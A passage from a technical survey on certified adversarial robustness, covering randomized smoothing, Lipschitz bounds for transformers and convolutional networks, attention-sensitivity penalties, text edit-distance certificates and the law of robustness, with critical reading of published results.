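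The guarantee uses the probit of p, the number z for which a standard normal variable is below z with probability p. The probit is 1/σ-Lipschitz whatever the network, for the following reason:

1. Write the noise as σg, where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. When the input moves in some direction, p changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of g's component in that direction, counting it as zero whenever the answer isn't "cat".
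2. For a given p, this average is largest if the network answers "cat" exactly when the component is above a threshold. The threshold must be −z for the total probability to equal p.
3. In this worst case, the average equals the height of the normal density at z. The rate of change of p is therefore at most this height divided by σ.
4. The slope of the probit with respect to p is 1 divided by the same height. The heights cancel, which leaves 1/σ.

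Step 2 covers every possible way of dividing the noisy inputs into "cat" and "not cat", so attention and layer normalization need no special treatment. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as p is above 1/2, where the probit is zero. The certified radius is therefore at least σ · z. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, z is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. A radius of 36/255 requires a p of only about 0.71.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound on p from a finite number of noisy samples. Even if every sample gives the same answer, the bound stays below 1. The following table shows the largest radius that the method can certify at 99.9% confidence with σ = 0.25.

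| Noisy samples, all with the same answer | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Each sample requires a full pass through the network, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples takes 100 times as much computation and raises the maximum radius by only about half. At a fixed p, the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise makes the image harder to recognize and usually lowers p.

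The guarantee is also weaker because it is probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average, and repeating the procedure can give a different radius. The guarantee applies only to the network's majority vote over all possible noise, so the original network may still be easy to fool when used alone.

Noise with σ = 0.25 moves an ordinary ImageNet input by a Euclidean distance of about 97, and a network trained on clean images may fail on such inputs. Salman and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by placing a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and BEiT, a large vision transformer, as the classifier. They reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

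### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They add that Lipschitz-bounded transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification. They are discussing networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. The smoothed BEiT classifier shows that their judgement doesn't extend to probabilistic certificates.

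Within that scope, the CertViT results mostly support it. Gupta and Verma do report certificates at the usual radius of 36/255, but for fewer images than BRONet, a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, their transformer certified 33.1% of images, compared with 70.6% for BRONet, which was much larger and trained without generated images. On ImageNet, their best transformer certified 21.7%, compared with 37.6% for BRONet, and the 21.7% is valid only if the bound accounts for layer normalization.

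## Does a smaller Lipschitz bound make a network more robust?

A smaller Lipschitz bound does not by itself make a network more robust. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 100 divides its Lipschitz constant by 100, but the highest score stays the highest for every input, so the same adversarial examples fool the classifier. The margins also shrink 100-fold, so the certified radii stay the same. A Lipschitz bound is therefore informative about robustness only when compared with the margins.

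Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz networks are not inherently worse classifiers, contrary to a common view. If a network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, dividing its scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy or its robustness. A constant of 1 limits how steeply the scores can change, but not the shape of the boundaries between classes. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels, and it memorized 99.96% of them.

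Two 1-Lipschitz networks can also make identical decisions and have very different certificates. Suppose there are two classes and the sign of a single score f(x) gives the class. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is |f(x)|. The certificates are largest when f is the signed distance function, which is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The certified radius then equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An ordinary network divided by L may have the same boundary and therefore the same true robustness. But if it is steep in only a few places, its scores elsewhere are much smaller than the distance, and so are its certificates.

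### Accuracy, robustness and the loss temperature

The training loss largely determines how a 1-Lipschitz network uses its limited slope. Béthune and colleagues study the usual two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−τyf(x))), where y is 1 or −1 and τ, which they call the temperature, multiplies the score f(x). A high τ therefore corresponds to a low temperature t in the earlier section on convolutional networks. Raising τ has the same effect as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant. Training can produce this effect in an ordinary network by increasing the weights, but the constraint on a 1-Lipschitz network prevents that.

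For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line and two classes are equally common. Class A has 90% of its examples at 0 and 10% at 2, while class B has 10% at 1 and 90% at 3. One 1-Lipschitz function zigzags between 0.5 and −0.5 and classifies every point correctly. Another, the straight line 1.5 − x, misclassifies the two small groups.

| Function | Accuracy | Radius where correct | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 10 |
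|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 100% | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.007 |
| Straight line | 90% | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

At τ = 1, the default in common software, the less accurate function has the lower loss. It misclassifies the small groups but has a larger radius on the big ones. At τ = 10, the more accurate function has the lower loss. Béthune and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network on classes that each had a large and a small cluster. They attribute part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to the default τ. With a suitable τ, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt, trained for large margins, reached 85.0% clean accuracy without generated images.

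As τ approaches zero, training maximizes the average certified radius, with the radius of each misclassified example counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes don't overlap.

### Two dense networks under attack

Lowering a network's Lipschitz bound should make it more robust if its margins don't shrink as much as the bound. Newhouse and colleagues tested this with two dense ReLU networks that both classified about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The networks' Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8 in the RMS norm, or about 0.87 and 435 in Euclidean distance. A margin of 1 would certify a radius of 0.81 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second.

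They attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with perturbations of increasing Euclidean size. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly. On unaltered images it gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did, but this probability also fell more slowly under attack. Its lower initial confidence suggests smaller margins, so the 500-fold difference between the bounds probably overstates the difference in certified radii.

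The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, because the networks also differed in how they were trained. Newhouse and colleagues trained the first using Muon with a learning rate of 0.23, no weight decay and a soft cap on the singular values, and the second using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0081 and a weight decay of 0.1. The optimizer alone could matter a lot, since Khromov and Singh found much larger Jacobian norms after training with Adam than with plain stochastic gradient descent. Attacking a third network, trained with Muon but without the cap, would help separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the bound. The published comparison also covers only one pair of networks.

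### Penalties on the sensitivity of attention

Several groups have added a penalty to the training loss of transformers that is meant to make attention less sensitive. Two of these methods, SpecFormer and JaSMin, leave the architecture unchanged. SpecFormer penalizes the squares of the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices in every head, while JaSMin penalizes attention weights to which the softmax is most sensitive.

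*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* compares the two on ViT-B, starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 2/255. For each penalty, it shows the version with the highest accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD, which takes only four steps here.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
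|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 98.6% | 45.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SpecFormer | 98.4% | 47.5% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | JaSMin | 98.2% | 51.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 90.9% | 26.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SpecFormer | 91.0% | 28.3% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin | 89.1% | 33.5% | 3.7% |

JaSMin raises accuracy by more than six points under PGD but by less than two under AutoAttack. No version of either penalty kept more than 4.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, so most of the images classified correctly under PGD were correct only because that attack was weak. The test is demanding because these perturbations can be about three times as large as the usual Euclidean radius for certificates.

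Yudin and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norm of the trained CIFAR-100 models, excluding the first layer. JaSMin lowered it considerably, while SpecFormer barely changed the average norm. So a network can become measurably less sensitive near its data and still fail on nearly every image under a strong attack. The reduction may be too small, or the margins may have shrunk along with the sensitivity.

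Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, report much larger gains. Their method, the Attention-Regularized Transformer, computes an upper bound on every partial derivative of an attention layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, and uses the sum of these bounds over all layers as a penalty. They tested it on BERT with two text tasks, judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) and judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The attacks could change up to 40% of the words. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, BERT-Attack takes replacements from a language model, and TextBugger also introduces typing errors.

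| Task | Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI | ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

They also tested three small vision transformers, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. For ViT-S on CIFAR-10, ART raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.2% under FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. Under PGD-2, a short iterative attack, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 48.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.1%. SpecFormer reached 50.6% and 29.5% under the same two attacks, but under FGSM it did slightly worse than ordinary training on one of the other two architectures.

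Several details make these results hard to rely on:

- For ViT-S on CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-2 (26.3%) was higher than under FGSM (25.5%). An iterative attack with the same limit should be at least as strong as a single step, so PGD-2 may not have been working properly against this network.
- With ConViT-Ti, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.7% to 85.7%. A penalty on sensitivity is unlikely to have such an effect, so the two networks may have differed in some other way.
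- The main IMDB result has a clean accuracy of 91.9%, but in a separate test of different penalty strengths, clean accuracy was above 99% at most of them.

The penalty fell far more than the attacks' success did. In one layer of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the sum of the limits dropped from 833 to 0.04, a factor of about 20,000. A version of the scaling argument may explain this. A network can shrink the outputs of its attention layers and amplify the small differences in later layers, which lowers the penalty without making the whole network less sensitive.

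Neither paper reports an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. This matters because these penalties reduce the gradients that ordinary attacks follow. For example, when one token has nearly all the attention, the softmax has almost no gradient, but a larger change to the input could still move the attention elsewhere. The objection applies less to the JaSMin results, because the standard version of AutoAttack includes a component that doesn't use gradients. Bouri and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD-2 on images.

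None of these gains is a certificate. Bouri and colleagues report a "certified accuracy" of 93.8% on IMDB at a radius of 1 in word-vector space, but their formula only requires the predicted class's score to fall by less than the margin. It doesn't account for a simultaneous rise in another class's score. With a margin of 1, a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 0.6 would change the prediction. They also approximate the sensitivity in the formula from gradients, so the radius is an estimate.

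### Text and edit distance

A valid radius in the space of word vectors must still be converted into a number of word replacements before it guarantees anything about text. Suppose an attacker can replace a word only with synonyms whose vectors are within a distance d of the original. Replacing m words then moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most d√m, so a certified radius r covers any m smaller than (r/d)². With r = 1 and d = 0.4, this allows up to six replacements. If the nearest synonym is farther away than r, the certificate covers no replacements.

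A robustness radius must be compared with distances in the full embedding space. Bouri and colleagues illustrate their radii by drawing circles around the word "fantastic" in a two-dimensional projection of BERT's word vectors, and treat every synonym inside a circle as a safe replacement. Projecting the vectors onto two perpendicular directions can shorten the distances between them but not lengthen them, so a word inside the circle may be outside the ball of that radius in the full space.

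Comparing texts position by position can also exaggerate the effect of an insertion or deletion. Deleting the first word of a 100-word text moves the other 99 words forward by one place, so the distance is large although only one word is missing. The Levenshtein distance avoids this because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, which is 1 in this case.

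According to Brau and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended this distance to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to it. A single pass through the network then certifies robustness to a number of edits. For example, if each edit can reduce the margin by at most 0.5, a margin of 1.4 certifies robustness to two edits.

The method covers convolutional text classifiers, not transformers. Convolutions suit this distance because an edit has only a local effect. If a kernel spans three words, inserting a word affects only the few windows around it, and the other windows produce the same outputs, apart from shifts in position. In an attention layer, every token can attend to the inserted one, so one insertion can change every output.

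### Whether some tasks need a large constant

Training for a small constant would be futile if the task itself required a large one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions, a model with too few parameters can't fit its training data with a small Lipschitz constant. For n training examples with d input values each, a model with p parameters must have a constant of at least about

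√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the noise and the data. The inputs are scaled to have a typical length of about 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The formula gives a constant of about 10 for a model with 1.5 million parameters, and a constant near 1 requires about 154 million.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

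- The labels contain noise that the inputs can't predict, and the model fits the training labels more closely than this noise would allow without memorization.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the distribution.
- The parameters aren't extremely large, and a small change in them changes the model's outputs only slightly.

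The proof is a counting argument. By isoperimetry, one fixed function with constant L matches the noise in n labels with probability roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real images. Neighbouring pixels are closely related, so photographs probably vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixel values. Using a smaller effective dimension for d lowers the required constant.

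The main reply is that well-separated classes permit a small constant, as Huster and colleagues showed. For two classes A and B that are more than a distance c apart, one suitable function is

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2.

The function f is 1-Lipschitz, exceeds c/2 on class A, and is below −c/2 on class B. Béthune and colleagues conclude that some 1-Lipschitz GroupSort network classifies such data without error, because these networks can approximate f closely enough to preserve its sign on both classes. They cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separated.

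The two results are compatible. The reply shows that a suitable function exists but doesn't limit the size of the network that computes it. Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound requires noisy labels, so it doesn't apply when the classes are separated and every label is correct.

The 1-Lipschitz network that memorized random labels doesn't contradict the lower bound either. Bubeck and Sellke measure fit by squared error against labels of a fixed size, whereas a classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score, even by a tiny margin. Scaling up the network's scores to match such labels would increase its Lipschitz constant by the same factor.
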